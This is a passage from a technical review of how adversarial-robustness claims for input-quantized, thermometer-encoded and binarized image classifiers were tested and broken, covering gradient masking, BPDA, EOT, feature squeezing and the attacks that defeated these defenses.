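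An attack on random rounding needs more than EOT. For each random draw, the rounded value is a staircase function of x with a derivative of zero between jumps, so averaging the gradients gives zero. Yet the average rounded value equals x, which has a derivative of 1. The equation above fails because the staircase has jumps. An attacker can use BPDA within each draw and then average the gradients, as Athalye and colleagues did against two defenses that were random and non-differentiable. Huang and colleagues list EOT among the ways to overcome zero gradients in quantized networks, but with ordinary rounding, every gradient it averages is zero.

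Averaging also doesn't help if the attacker optimizes the wrong quantity. Tramèr and colleagues examined a detector that adds noise to an image and rejects it if the class scores change in an unusual way. Its inventors had attacked it using PGD with EOT, with little success, and reported detecting 71.4% of attacks. PGD pushes the wrong class's score abnormally high, which the detector can detect. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the image's scores match those of a clean image from another class. With one source of noise, the detector caught 17% of these attacks, and it caught none when they added EOT.

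Some defenses adjust an image so many times that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Athalye and colleagues propose attacking these defenses with a change of variable. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the defense would leave unchanged, and then searches over z.

### Warning signs and their limits

Athalye and colleagues list several results that suggest an attack is failing because of masking. All of them rest on the principle that an attacker with more information, more steps or a larger budget can do everything a weaker attacker can, and so should never do worse.

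FGSM should not beat PGD. If it does, PGD is probably stuck at a point where small steps no longer raise the loss. But this comparison can miss masking caused by rounding, because when the gradient is exactly zero, both attacks fail and PGD does no worse than FGSM.

Black-box attacks should not beat white-box attacks either. The binarized network of Bernhard and colleagues, which lost far more accuracy to an attack that used only its outputs than to FGSM, shows this sign clearly. Tramèr and colleagues explain it with an undefended network whose final class scores are very finely rounded. Backpropagation gives zero, but an attacker can still estimate the slope by comparing the outputs at two nearby points:

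slope along v ≈ ( L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv) ) / 2η

The distance η must be large enough for the rounded scores to change.

If the black-box attack does worse than the white-box attack, as it should, it may simply be weak. According to Carlini and colleagues, gradient-free attacks can need more than 100,000 queries per image, and the ones available in 2019 did poorly against randomized defenses. Attacks that need class probabilities also fail when the model doesn't reveal them. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claim of less than about 50% accuracy.

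Attacks should also succeed more often as the budget grows, and always when there is no limit. On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn any image into the same uniform gray, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If accuracy stays high at that budget, the attack is broken. *Keep It Real* (2025), which tests defenses based on image compression, also infers that a defense's robustness at small budgets is more likely to be genuine if the defense fails at large ones. This inference is weaker, because an attack may succeed easily with a budget of 64/255 and still miss most adversarial examples at 8/255.

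Random search should not find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. The recommended test draws at least 100,000 random points within the perturbation budget. Tramèr and colleagues tried random perturbations on a complicated MNIST classifier that had resisted standard attacks, and its accuracy fell below 50% after a few thousand trials per image. The classifier was random and sometimes misclassified clean images, so repeated tries were enough to produce errors. However, a random search that finds nothing is weak evidence of robustness, because the effects of random noise mostly cancel.

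Researchers have since tested the gradient more directly. *DRIFT* (2025) compares the slope from backpropagation with the slope from the formula above and finds only small differences. With ordinary rounding, this comparison can be misleading if η is too small for any value to cross a threshold, because both slopes are then zero. A test in *Keep It Real* avoids this problem by replacing one defense's gradient with random noise. The attack works about as well as before, which suggests that the original gradient contained almost no useful information.

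None of these tests can certify a defense. Carlini and colleagues call the items on their longer checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation, and note that some of the strongest defenses don't meet all of them. Tramèr and colleagues completely defeated the noise-based detector, although they had seen no clear warning signs in its original evaluation. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree, so a model may show some masking and still be somewhat robust.

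Newer papers still use these signs as proof of robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) checks three of them to rule out obfuscated gradients. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) infers genuine robustness from similar results under gradient-based and gradient-free attacks, but the results can also be similar because both attacks are weak.

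### The 2018 case study

Athalye and colleagues applied their methods to the nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They kept to each paper's threat model. Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly.

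| Defense | Type of obfuscated gradient | Images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding of pixels | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Image transformations, including lower color depth | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Detector based on distances to neighboring images | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Randomly switched-off activations | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
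| PixelDefend: moves the image toward more probable ones | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN: replaces the image with a generated one | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Mądry's adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The figures are for each defense alone, although three of the papers also combined theirs with adversarial training. Two of the broken defenses involved rounding the input. Defense-GAN was only partly broken. Adversarial examples exist among the images its generator can produce, but the defense doesn't reproduce those images exactly, and BPDA succeeded only 45% of the time.

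The two surviving defenses both train on adversarial examples. Cascade adversarial training is much weaker, with 15% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.015, where Mądry's network keeps over 70%. The inventors of cascade training had run a strong attack themselves and reported a similarly low figure. Robustness is easier to measure when gradients aren't masked, but a network with unmasked gradients can still be vulnerable.

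Nine papers from one conference can't show how common obfuscated gradients were among all defenses. But these papers had passed peer review, and most included some white-box attack.

### Adaptive evaluation since 2018

Carlini and colleagues turned these lessons into a checklist in 2019. They warn that quantization makes gradient masking much more likely, and recommend that defenders show their attack works on an undefended model with the same non-differentiable parts. For example, anyone claiming that a special training method makes a 4-bit network robust should first show that the same attack defeats an ordinary 4-bit network. If it doesn't, the rounding may be blocking the attack, and the training method may contribute nothing.

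Another item on the checklist is whether the attack has run long enough. With a budget of 8 and steps of size 1, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 iterations. Doubling the number of iterations should not increase the success rate. Carlini and colleagues also recommend repeating the attack from at least ten random starting points and testing any new attack on a model known to be weak.

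By 2020, nearly all new defense papers included an adaptive attack, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless broke all 13 defenses they selected from leading conferences, including an ensemble of networks with different precisions. A common mistake in the defense papers was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one.

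One of the 13 defenses closely resembles a quantized network. It keeps only the k largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, and its inventors designed it to make gradients useless. As the image changes, the loss stays almost constant and then jumps, so the gradient describes only the current plateau. The original evaluation reported 50.0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 when the network also had adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope around each image from 20,000 random perturbations, and 100 steps of this attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%. Adversarial training without the defense would have done far better, because the attack used for training had failed to find adversarial examples and the network never learned to resist them.

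They conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, since no single strategy would have defeated all 13 defenses. Croce and Hein took a different approach in the same year with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that they offer as a minimum test. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes. One of these uses the cross-entropy loss and the other the difference of logits ratio,

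DLR = −( z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

where z_y is the correct class's score and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so large scores alone can't make its gradient vanish. The third attack, FAB, also uses gradients, while the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs.

AutoAttack can easily overestimate a quantized network's robustness. If the software returns the true derivative of rounding, which is zero almost everywhere, three of AutoAttack's four attacks have no gradient to follow. That leaves only Square Attack, which needs no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries per image. If the software uses the straight-through estimator, as it often does for training, the same three attacks become BPDA attacks. An AutoAttack result therefore means little unless the evaluators say how they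 differentiated the rounding.

### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack remains the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference ranking for adversarial robustness, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). But reliable evaluation is still an open problem. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor et al., 2025) criticizes unverified attack code and comparisons that give attacks different amounts of computation, and offers a benchmark that ranks attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, describes evaluation as contested and reports that even TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, can mask gradients with certain settings. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that robustness to small perturbations is still largely unsolved, and that attacks on language models are even harder to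 evaluate because success is difficult to define.

Automation has advanced further than Tramèr and colleagues expected. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) give AI agents a defense's paper and code and ask them to write an attack. In the paper's final version, the agents together broke 37% of the 51 implementations of real defenses and 87% of the 24 simplified ones from a training course. Some of the real defenses already had published attacks, which the models may have seen in training. However, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones can probably do better.

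The standard robustness rankings are little help in judging quantized networks. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that public leaderboards excluded defenses with non-differentiable or random parts because they were hard to evaluate. A network that rounds its activations would be excluded if the rounding counts as part of the defense. Claims about the robustness of such networks therefore depend mostly on which attacks their developers chose and whether those attacks could work despite the rounding.

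## Lowering the precision of the input image

A defender can round the input and leave the network unchanged. This is the easiest quantization defense to implement, because it takes a few lines of code and works with any trained classifier. Most of the proposals date from 2017 to 2019, and attackers who accounted for the rounding defeated the best-known ones within about a year. Bit-depth reduction still appears in newer defenses, such as the 2025 malware defense mentioned in the previous section.

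### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, observe that images contain more detail than a classifier needs, which gives attackers more ways to construct adversarial examples. They remove some of this detail with "squeezers". One squeezer reduces the color depth. To keep i bits, it multiplies each pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1) by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds to a whole number and divides by 2ⁱ − 1. The others blur the image. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, and non-local means averages similar patches from different parts of the image.

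Xu and colleagues don't recommend a squeezer as a defense on its own, because an attacker who knows about it can exploit it. Against 1-bit rounding, the attacker can submit an image that looks uniformly gray, with every pixel at 0.49 or 0.51, and the rounding will turn it into any black-and-white picture the attacker likes. They use squeezing to detect attacks instead. The system classifies the image before and after squeezing and adds up the differences between the two sets of class probabilities:

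score = Σᵢ | pᵢ(x) − pᵢ(squeezed x) |

The score is 0 if the predictions are identical and 2 if the network is certain of one class before squeezing and of another afterward. Suppose the network gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10% for the original image, but 20% and 80% for the squeezed one. Each probability changes by 0.7, so the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. With several squeezers, the system takes the largest score and rejects the image if that score exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues chose the threshold so that the system would reject at most 5% of the clean images used to set it.

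They tested the detector with up to eleven attacks, each on 100 images, by attackers who didn't know that it was there:

| Images | Squeezers | Threshold | Successful attacks detected | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 bit, median filter | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 bits, median filter, non-local means | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 5 bits, median filter, non-local means | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 8.33% |

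On photographs, rounding contributes little to these results. The median filter alone detected 83.6% of the successful attacks on CIFAR-10, while rounding to 4 bits, the best color depth, detected 44.6%. Rounding to 1 bit detected only 1.3%, because it changes the predictions for clean photographs so much that the threshold had to be 1.9997, just below the maximum. On MNIST, where most pixels are already black or white, a threshold of 0.0005 was enough, and 1-bit rounding alone detected 90.3%.

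The detection rates also depend on which attacks the researchers include. Most of the eleven look for a very small change that fools the network, and squeezing often undoes such a change. FGSM and BIM work within a fixed budget, and the detector did much worse against them. On CIFAR-10, FGSM with a budget of 0.016, half the usual one, fooled the network on 85% of images, and the detector caught 20.8% of those. About two thirds of the FGSM images fooled the network and escaped detection, even though the attack was three years old and was not adapted to the defense. Xu and colleagues suspect that squeezing works poorly against these attacks because their perturbations are larger.

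A rejection rate of 5% would also be high for a system that receives mostly clean images. When Xu and colleagues lowered the rate to 1.28% on CIFAR-10 to compare their detector with another one, their detector caught 61.88% of successful attacks.

### Attacks on feature squeezing

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked an earlier version of the detector with full knowledge of how it worked. They first attacked the rounding alone. They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on the network without rounding, and after each step they rounded the current image and checked whether the network misclassified it. They restarted the search from several random points and kept the successful image closest to the original. Because the gradient is computed without the rounding, this method relies on finding, by chance, images that still fool the network after rounding.

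For the full detector, they followed the gradients of two copies of the network, one given the plain image and the other the blurred image. They again left the rounded image out of the gradient but included it in the score, which had to stay below 0.3076.

These attacks succeeded on every image. The table gives the average Euclidean size of the changes they needed.

| Defense | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
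|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Rounding to 1 bit (MNIST) or 3 bits (CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median filter, 2 by 2 pixels | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Detector with both squeezers | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On CIFAR-10, a change of 0.601 is about 2.8 units per pixel value on the scale from 0 to 255, which is hard to see. The detector even rated the attacked images less suspicious than clean ones, with an average score of 0.168 against 0.225. On MNIST, a change of 4.76 is about 17% of the full range per pixel, so the defense had some effect.

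Rounding made the attack need 2.8 times as much change on MNIST and 4.4 times as much on CIFAR-10. At least on CIFAR-10, part of this increase comes from the weakness of the attack. An image that gets past the full detector must produce almost the same wrong prediction before and after rounding, so it will nearly always defeat rounding alone too. But the attack on the full detector needed a change of only 0.601, while the attack on rounding alone needed 0.945. The attack on rounding alone must therefore have missed adversarial examples much closer to the original images.

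In the final version of their paper, Xu and colleagues ran this attack on their own MNIST detector, which has a far lower threshold. The untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class, succeeded on 68% of images, and the targeted attacks succeeded on 44% and 24%. They object that the attack could change pixels without limit and that many of the resulting images were unrecognizable or obviously suspicious. When they clipped the perturbations to 0.3, the untargeted attack succeeded on only 1% of images.

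This is a fair objection to the 68%, but the 1% is weak evidence of robustness. The attack tries to keep the Euclidean distance small, and the largest pixel change in its successful images averaged 0.79. Clipping such changes can make the attack fail even if a search that stayed within the budget from the start would have succeeded. Xu and colleagues also ran the attack only on MNIST, because they had no implementation of the non-local blur that worked with the attack code.

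They also tried making the rounding unpredictable by drawing the cutoff between black and white from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.0625, instead of fixing it at 0.5. The success rate of the untargeted attack fell from 68% to 17%. An attacker who optimized against cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together, a simple form of EOT, raised it to 46.5%, though with even larger changes to the images.

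An attacker doesn't need to know about the detector to get past it. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, used standard attacks with stronger settings. The detector scores an image by how much its prediction changes after squeezing. If the wrong class leads by a wide margin, it usually still leads after squeezing, so the score stays low. In Carlini and Wagner's attack, the parameter κ sets this margin. Xu and colleagues had tested with κ = 10, and Sharma and Chen used higher values. The table shows untargeted attacks on the CIFAR-10 detector, with the largest change to any pixel in an image, averaged over the successful images.

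| Attack | Success rate | Largest change to a pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, κ = 10 | 32% | 0.033 |
| Carlini and Wagner, κ = 30 | 78% | 0.073 |
| Carlini and Wagner, κ = 50 | 96% | 0.130 |
| Carlini and Wagner, κ = 70 | 100% | 0.243 |
| BIM | 100% | 0.070 |

They also tested EAD, a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that penalizes the total absolute change as well as the Euclidean change. EAD did better than the original attack when κ was low. On MNIST with κ = 20, it succeeded on 80% of images, compared with 15% for the original.

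The changes in the table are larger than the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.031. Sharma and Chen argue that the images still look normal, although on MNIST, BIM needed a budget of 0.9 to succeed every time and visibly distorted the digits. Their results show that the reported detection rates depended on weak attack settings, but they don't show how well the detector works within the standard budget. The best evidence for that is Xu and colleagues' own FGSM result.

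In 2018, Guo and colleagues also tested bit-depth reduction as a defense on ImageNet, along with cropping, JPEG compression and two ways of reconstructing parts of the image. The strongest of these five transformations kept accuracy above 60%. However, *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (Panda, Chakraborty and Roy, 2019) points out that the attacker in those tests knew the network but not the transformation. Athalye and colleagues defeated bit-depth reduction using BPDA with the identity. The 0% accuracy in the previous section's table is for the strongest of the five transformations, not for bit-depth reduction, which was only a baseline.

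### Thermometer encoding

*Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) proposed a different way of making the input coarser. It starts from Goodfellow's hypothesis that networks are vulnerable because they respond almost linearly to their inputs. In an ordinary first layer, a pixel with value x and weight w contributes w·x, which is a straight line when plotted against x. Reducing the color depth turns the line into a staircase, but the staircase still follows the line. Thermometer encoding gives each brightness level its own weight, so each step can go up or down by any amount.

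With ten levels, a pixel becomes a list of ten bits, and bit k is 1 if the pixel value is greater than k/10. A value of 0.66 is greater than 0.1 through 0.6, so its code is 1111110000. The 2017 workshop version of *Thermometer Encoding* swaps the 0s and 1s, giving 0000001111, which contains the same information.

A pixel of 0.66 contributes w₁ + w₂ + … + w₆ to a neuron in the first layer, where each w is the weight of one bit. If the pixel rises to 0.71, the seventh bit switches on and adds w₇, which may be positive, negative or close to zero. The network could learn to respond to medium gray and ignore black and white, which it could not do with a single weight per pixel.

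A one-hot code, which would represent 0.66 as 0000001000, offers the same freedom. But any two one-hot codes are equally different, while the thermometer codes of neighboring levels differ by only one bit. The thermometer code did better in most of the experiments. Either code could preserve an 8-bit image exactly with 256 levels, but the networks used 16.

Quantizing the input to 16 levels leaves the attacker most of their options. The thresholds are 1/16 = 0.0625 apart, about twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.031. If pixel values are evenly spread, the attacker can therefore push about 93% of them across a threshold, switching at most one bit per pixel. Any robustness must come mainly from how the network learns to respond to these switches.

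Ordinary PGD cannot attack this network, because the bits jump between 0 and 1 and have no useful derivative with respect to the pixels. Buckman and colleagues therefore designed two other attacks for use in testing and adversarial training. Discrete gradient ascent computes the gradient with respect to the bits and moves every pixel to a permitted level at each step. Logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA) represents each pixel as a weighted mixture of permitted levels, adjusts the weights over several steps, and chooses a single level for each pixel only at the end.

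LS-PGA was always the stronger of the two attacks, but its use of mixtures may explain why it turned out to be weak. A mixture of 70% of one level and 30% of the level below contains a bit with the value 0.7, so the gradient describes how the network responds to an input that no real image can produce. Choosing a single level at the end can then undo the attack's progress.

Buckman and colleagues reported that combining thermometer encoding with adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 50.00% to 79.16% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.20% to 94.30% on MNIST. The 50.00% baseline comes from Mądry's adversarially trained network without the encoding. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. The encoding increased the CIFAR-10 networks' parameter count by only 0.08%, so network size could not explain the gain. Even without adversarial training, a network with the encoding kept 50% accuracy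 under LS-PGA.

### How the encoding failed

Athalye and colleagues defeated thermometer encoding with BPDA. They needed a smooth function that resembles the encoding, and for l levels they chose

τ̂ₖ(x) = min( max( x − k/l, 0 ), 1 )

For a pixel of 0.66 and ten levels, this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding each number up to the next whole number gives 1111110000, the real code. (The printed formula uses rounding down, which would give ten zeros.)

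The attack follows the BPDA steps in the previous section, with the real code in the forward pass. Backpropagation gives one derivative for each bit, and the smooth function combines these into a single derivative for the pixel. For a pixel value of 0.66, the smooth function has a derivative of 1 for the first six bits and 0 for the other four, so the pixel's derivative is the sum of the derivatives for the first six bits.

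This gradient is crude. Raising the pixel from 0.66 to 0.71 would switch on the seventh bit, but the smooth function has a derivative of zero for that bit. Its derivative is nonzero only for the six bits that would not change. The attack still succeeds because the errors matter less over many steps. Athalye and colleagues used 100 to 10,000 steps, while the CIFAR-10 tests with LS-PGA had used 7.

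| CIFAR-10 network | Attack | Budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding only | LS-PGA | 0.031 | 50% |
| Encoding only | BPDA | 0.015 | 1% |
| Encoding only | BPDA | 0.031 | 0% |
| Encoding and adversarial training | LS-PGA | 0.031 | 80% |
| Encoding and adversarial training | Transfer from another adversarially trained network | 0.031 | 67% |
| Encoding and adversarial training | BPDA | 0.031 | 30% |
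| Adversarial training only | PGD | 0.031 | 47% |

Without adversarial training, the encoding gave no measurable benefit over an ordinary network. Adversarially trained networks were less robust with the encoding than without it (30% against 47%). Athalye and colleagues blame LS-PGA, the attack used in training. The network learned to resist the examples that LS-PGA found, but the attack missed many others.

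The original paper already contained evidence of this. Adversarial examples crafted on an adversarially trained network without the encoding reduced the accuracy of the network with the encoding to 67%. LS-PGA, which had full access to the network with the encoding, reduced it only to about 80%. So at least 13% of the test images had adversarial examples within the budget that LS-PGA failed to find. The 13-point difference is too large to be noise, and it is one of the warning signs described in the previous section.

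The workshop version also reports that running LS-PGA for more than 40 steps made no difference on MNIST. This shows that the attack had converged, but the result was falsely reassuring because an attack with a misleading gradient can converge and still miss adversarial examples.

Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, attacked the adversarially trained version without using its gradients or knowing that it had any defense. They added random noise of different strengths to the test images and recorded the network's logits for them. They then trained ordinary networks to reproduce these logits and ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on these substitutes, checking the results against the real network as they went. The attack succeeded on all 100 images with four substitutes and on 96 to 99 with one.

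The noise matters because it shows how the network's scores change around each image. In a test on an undefended MNIST network, substitutes trained with noise produced adversarial examples at an average Euclidean distance of 1.57, compared with 3.10 without noise and 1.25 for a direct white-box attack.

However, this attack doesn't test the original claim about thermometer encoding, because it didn't limit the change to each pixel. The average Euclidean change was 2.79. An image within a per-pixel budget of 0.031 can differ from the original by at most 0.031 × √3072 ≈ 1.72, so a typical example from this attack exceeds the budget. The relevant figure for that claim is still the 30% under BPDA.

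### Training on 2-bit images

Panda and colleagues train the network on images with rounded pixel values, whereas Xu and colleagues round the values only when they test it. With 2 bits, the 256 pixel values fall into four ranges of 64, and each value becomes the middle of its range: 32, 96, 160 or 224. Panda and colleagues conclude that training on such images greatly improves robustness, even without adversarial training.

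They tested it only with white-box FGSM. These are their CIFAR-10 results for networks with full-precision weights:

| Input | Adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 | Budget 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | No | 86.5% | 61.1% | 55.2% | 47.1% |
| 4 bits | No | 81.1% | 53.8% | 45.1% | 37.3% |
| 2 bits | No | 82% | 79.1% | 79.3% | 39.6% |
| 8 bits | Yes | 84.3% | 62.2% | 53.6% | 45.5% |
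| 2 bits | Yes | 83.1% | 82.7% | 82.7% | 43.9% |

The first row shows how weak the attack is, since an undefended network still had 61.1% accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 8/255. Robustness also does not rise steadily as the input gets coarser. The 4-bit network did worse than the 8-bit one at every budget.

With 2-bit images, accuracy is the same at budgets of 8 and 16, then falls by half at 32, which is half the width of a range. This would be surprising if the attacker were altering ordinary photographs, whose pixel values lie anywhere in a range, because doubling the budget from 8 to 16 should let about twice as many pixels cross into the next range. The results fit a procedure in which the attacker alters an image already reduced to 2 bits and the system then rounds it again. Every pixel would then start in the middle of its range, so a change smaller than 32 would have no effect.

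The MNIST results also suggest that the attack started from rounded images. With 2-bit inputs, accuracy was 97.4% at a budget of 0.1, 35.4% at 0.2 and 35.3% at 0.3. A black pixel in an original MNIST image has the value 0 and would have to rise by 64, or 0.25 of the full range, to round to a different value. Once the pixel has been rounded to 32, a rise of 32, or 0.125, is enough. This would explain why accuracy fell between 0.1 and 0.2. It barely changed at 0.3 because the next threshold is another 64 units away. The explanation is incomplete, since accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped by about three points even at a budget of 8.

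The 79% figure may apply only to an attacker who can change the image only after the system has rounded it. If pixel values are evenly spread, an attacker who can change each value in the original photograph by up to 8 could push about 19% of them into a neighboring range, and rounding would turn each of those changes into a change of 64. Panda and colleagues write that resisting multi-step attacks would require adversarial training. To test the 2-bit network properly, an evaluator would have to run PGD with BPDA on the original 8-bit images.

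## The case that binarized and ternary networks are robust

Unlike input rounding, binarization changes the network's weights and usually its activations. In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017, presented at ICLR 2018), Galloway, Taylor and Moussa made the first detailed case that this protects against adversarial examples. They claim that binarized networks resist some attacks better than full-precision networks and do no worse against the rest.

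### Why binary weights might help

The argument starts from Goodfellow's explanation that networks are vulnerable because they respond almost linearly to their inputs, which lets many small changes add up. A binarized activation instead stays constant until its input changes sign, then jumps. Binary weights are also a strong form of regularization. They limit what the network can learn, which makes it less likely to rely on accidental details of the training images.

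Galloway and colleagues also suspected that binarized networks are hard to attack for the same reason they are hard to train, since training and attacking both use gradients. They illustrated this with tiny networks that learned the logical AND of two inputs. With a binarized middle layer, the derivative of the output with respect to an input had sharp edges and peaks. With twice as many neurons, an attacker could use the derivative to find only two regions, and after those could only guess.

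The arguments about linearity and regularization concern how the network responds to images, so they could describe real robustness. The argument about training concerns only how hard it is to find adversarial examples with gradients, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who doesn't use the network's gradients.

### Four versions of one network

Galloway and colleagues tested four versions of a small image classifier, all with the first layer in full precision. The binarized versions use the straight-through estimator for their gradients.

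| Version | Weights after the first layer | Clean error on MNIST, smallest network | Clean error on MNIST, largest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | Ordinary | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Plain binary | -1 or +1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Scaled binary | -1 or +1, with a learned scale | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Random binary | Like scaled binary, but with one layer's weights drawn at random | 8% | 3% |

The smallest networks have 64 filters in the first layer and the largest have 256. The learned scale, around 0.01, multiplies the activations. It compensates for the much larger sums that weights of -1 and +1 produce, since full-precision weights are usually much smaller than 1.

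### Two attacks that disagree

The first attack was white-box FGSM. In the second, the attacker started with 150 images, trained a small substitute network to imitate the target's predictions, and ran FGSM on the substitute. The table shows the accuracy of the largest networks on MNIST.

| Version | FGSM, budget 0.1 | FGSM, budget 0.2 | FGSM, budget 0.3 | Transfer from substitute, budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
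| Full precision | 74% | 34% | 17% | 73% |
| Plain binary | 89% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Scaled binary | 73% | 37% | 16% | 54% |

Under white-box FGSM with a budget of 0.3, the plain binary network is 78% accurate, the full-precision network 17%, and the scaled binary network 16%. The two binary networks have equally coarse weights and activations, so if coarseness protected the plain one, it should have protected the scaled one too. They were trained separately and differ slightly in clean accuracy, but that can't plausibly explain a gap of 62 points.

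The transfer attack reverses the order. It fooled the plain binary network on 61% of the test images, while the white-box attack fooled it on 22%. So at least 39% of the images had an adversarial example within the budget that the white-box attack missed. A black-box attack beating a white-box one is a warning sign of gradient masking, and the full-precision and scaled binary networks don't show it.

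Adversarial training on FGSM examples raised the largest full-precision network's accuracy under FGSM at 0.3 from 17% to 70%, but lowered the plain binary network's from 78% to 58%. Galloway and colleagues suspect that the training started too late, when the binary weights had almost stopped changing sign. That would explain a lack of improvement better than it explains a 20-point drop. Some of the original 78% may have come from gradient masking that the adversarial training removed, though they didn't test this.

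PGD training worked better. With it, the largest scaled binary network had 85.6% accuracy under FGSM at 0.3, about the same as the full-precision network's 85%. The smallest binary network had 67%, compared with 80% for the smallest full-precision network. These tests support the claim that large binarized networks can benefit from adversarial training about as much as full-precision ones, though FGSM is too weak an attack to show how robust either kind is.

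On CIFAR-10, Galloway and colleagues reported results only for transfer attacks, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, almost ten times the usual one. Without adversarial training, the scaled binary networks kept 20% to 21% accuracy and the full-precision networks kept 22% to 23%. With adversarial training, the binary networks did slightly better than the full-precision ones, keeping 24% to 28% compared with 17% to 22%.

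### Two kinds of gradient masking

Galloway and colleagues themselves suspected that plain binarized networks mask their gradients in two ways. The first is by producing large class scores, which were about four times larger in the smallest plain binary network than in the scaled or full-precision ones. A lead of 5 for the correct class would become a lead of 20, enough for its probability to round to exactly 1. They compare this to defensive distillation, an older defense that also inflates the scores, which attackers can defeat by scaling them back down. Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, later used such rescaling to attack binarized networks with almost complete success.

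The second kind comes from the jumps in the activations, and the learned scale doesn't remove it. Galloway and colleagues think it is harder to overcome and gives even scaled binary networks an advantage against targeted attacks. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (2018) avoids the problem by searching with integer programming instead of gradients. Galloway and colleagues also think that regularization gives binarized networks better decision boundaries, but their main illustration is the tiny AND network.

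They then ran a targeted Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST. After 100 iterations, almost all the full-precision networks had zero accuracy, while the largest plain binary one had 22%. After 1,000 iterations, the plain binary network still had about 19%.

This attack has no perturbation budget, so it could in principle always succeed. The remaining 19% are therefore cases where the search failed, and they provide little evidence of how close the nearest adversarial examples were.

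### Randomly sampled weights

The random binary network has the most striking results. Each time it classifies an image, it draws new weights for its third convolutional layer. Training leaves a full-precision value w behind every binary weight, and this value sets the odds:

P(+1) = clamp( (w + 1)/2, 0, 1 )

If w is 0.4, the weight is +1 with probability 0.7 and −1 otherwise. Its average is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, the same as w.

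These are the accuracies under the Carlini-Wagner attack after 100 iterations:

| Filters in first layer | Plain binary | Random binary |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 7% | 71% |
| 128 | 12% | 57% |
| 256 | 22% | 46% |

After 1,000 iterations, the smallest random network's accuracy had fallen from 71% to 38%, still twice the plain binary network's 19%. But the random network is less accurate on unaltered images, misclassifying 8% of them.

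Galloway and colleagues explain that an iterative attack faces a different network at every step, which sends the attacker on a "wild goose chase". Bernhard and colleagues object that this is the stochastic gradient problem. Each step follows the gradient of one random network, but the attacker needs an image that fools most of the networks the defender might draw.

A single draw of the weight with w = 0.4 has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.4²) ≈ 0.92, more than twice its average. If the attacker averages over 10 independent draws, the standard deviation falls to 0.29, and with 100 draws it falls to 0.09. An attack that takes many small steps also averages out some of the noise, which may be why 1,000 iterations worked so much better than 100. Accuracy fell by 33 points between the two, so the attack had not converged at 100 iterations, and accuracy may fall below 38% with more than 1,000.

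The transfer attack avoids the problem because it doesn't use the random network's gradients. Galloway and colleagues ran it on random networks that were also trained with PGD, and the networks' accuracy was 56% to 78%, depending on size. Scaled binary networks with PGD training and fixed weights had 95% to 96% accuracy. Random weights seem to have made the network less robust to this attack.

### The missing test

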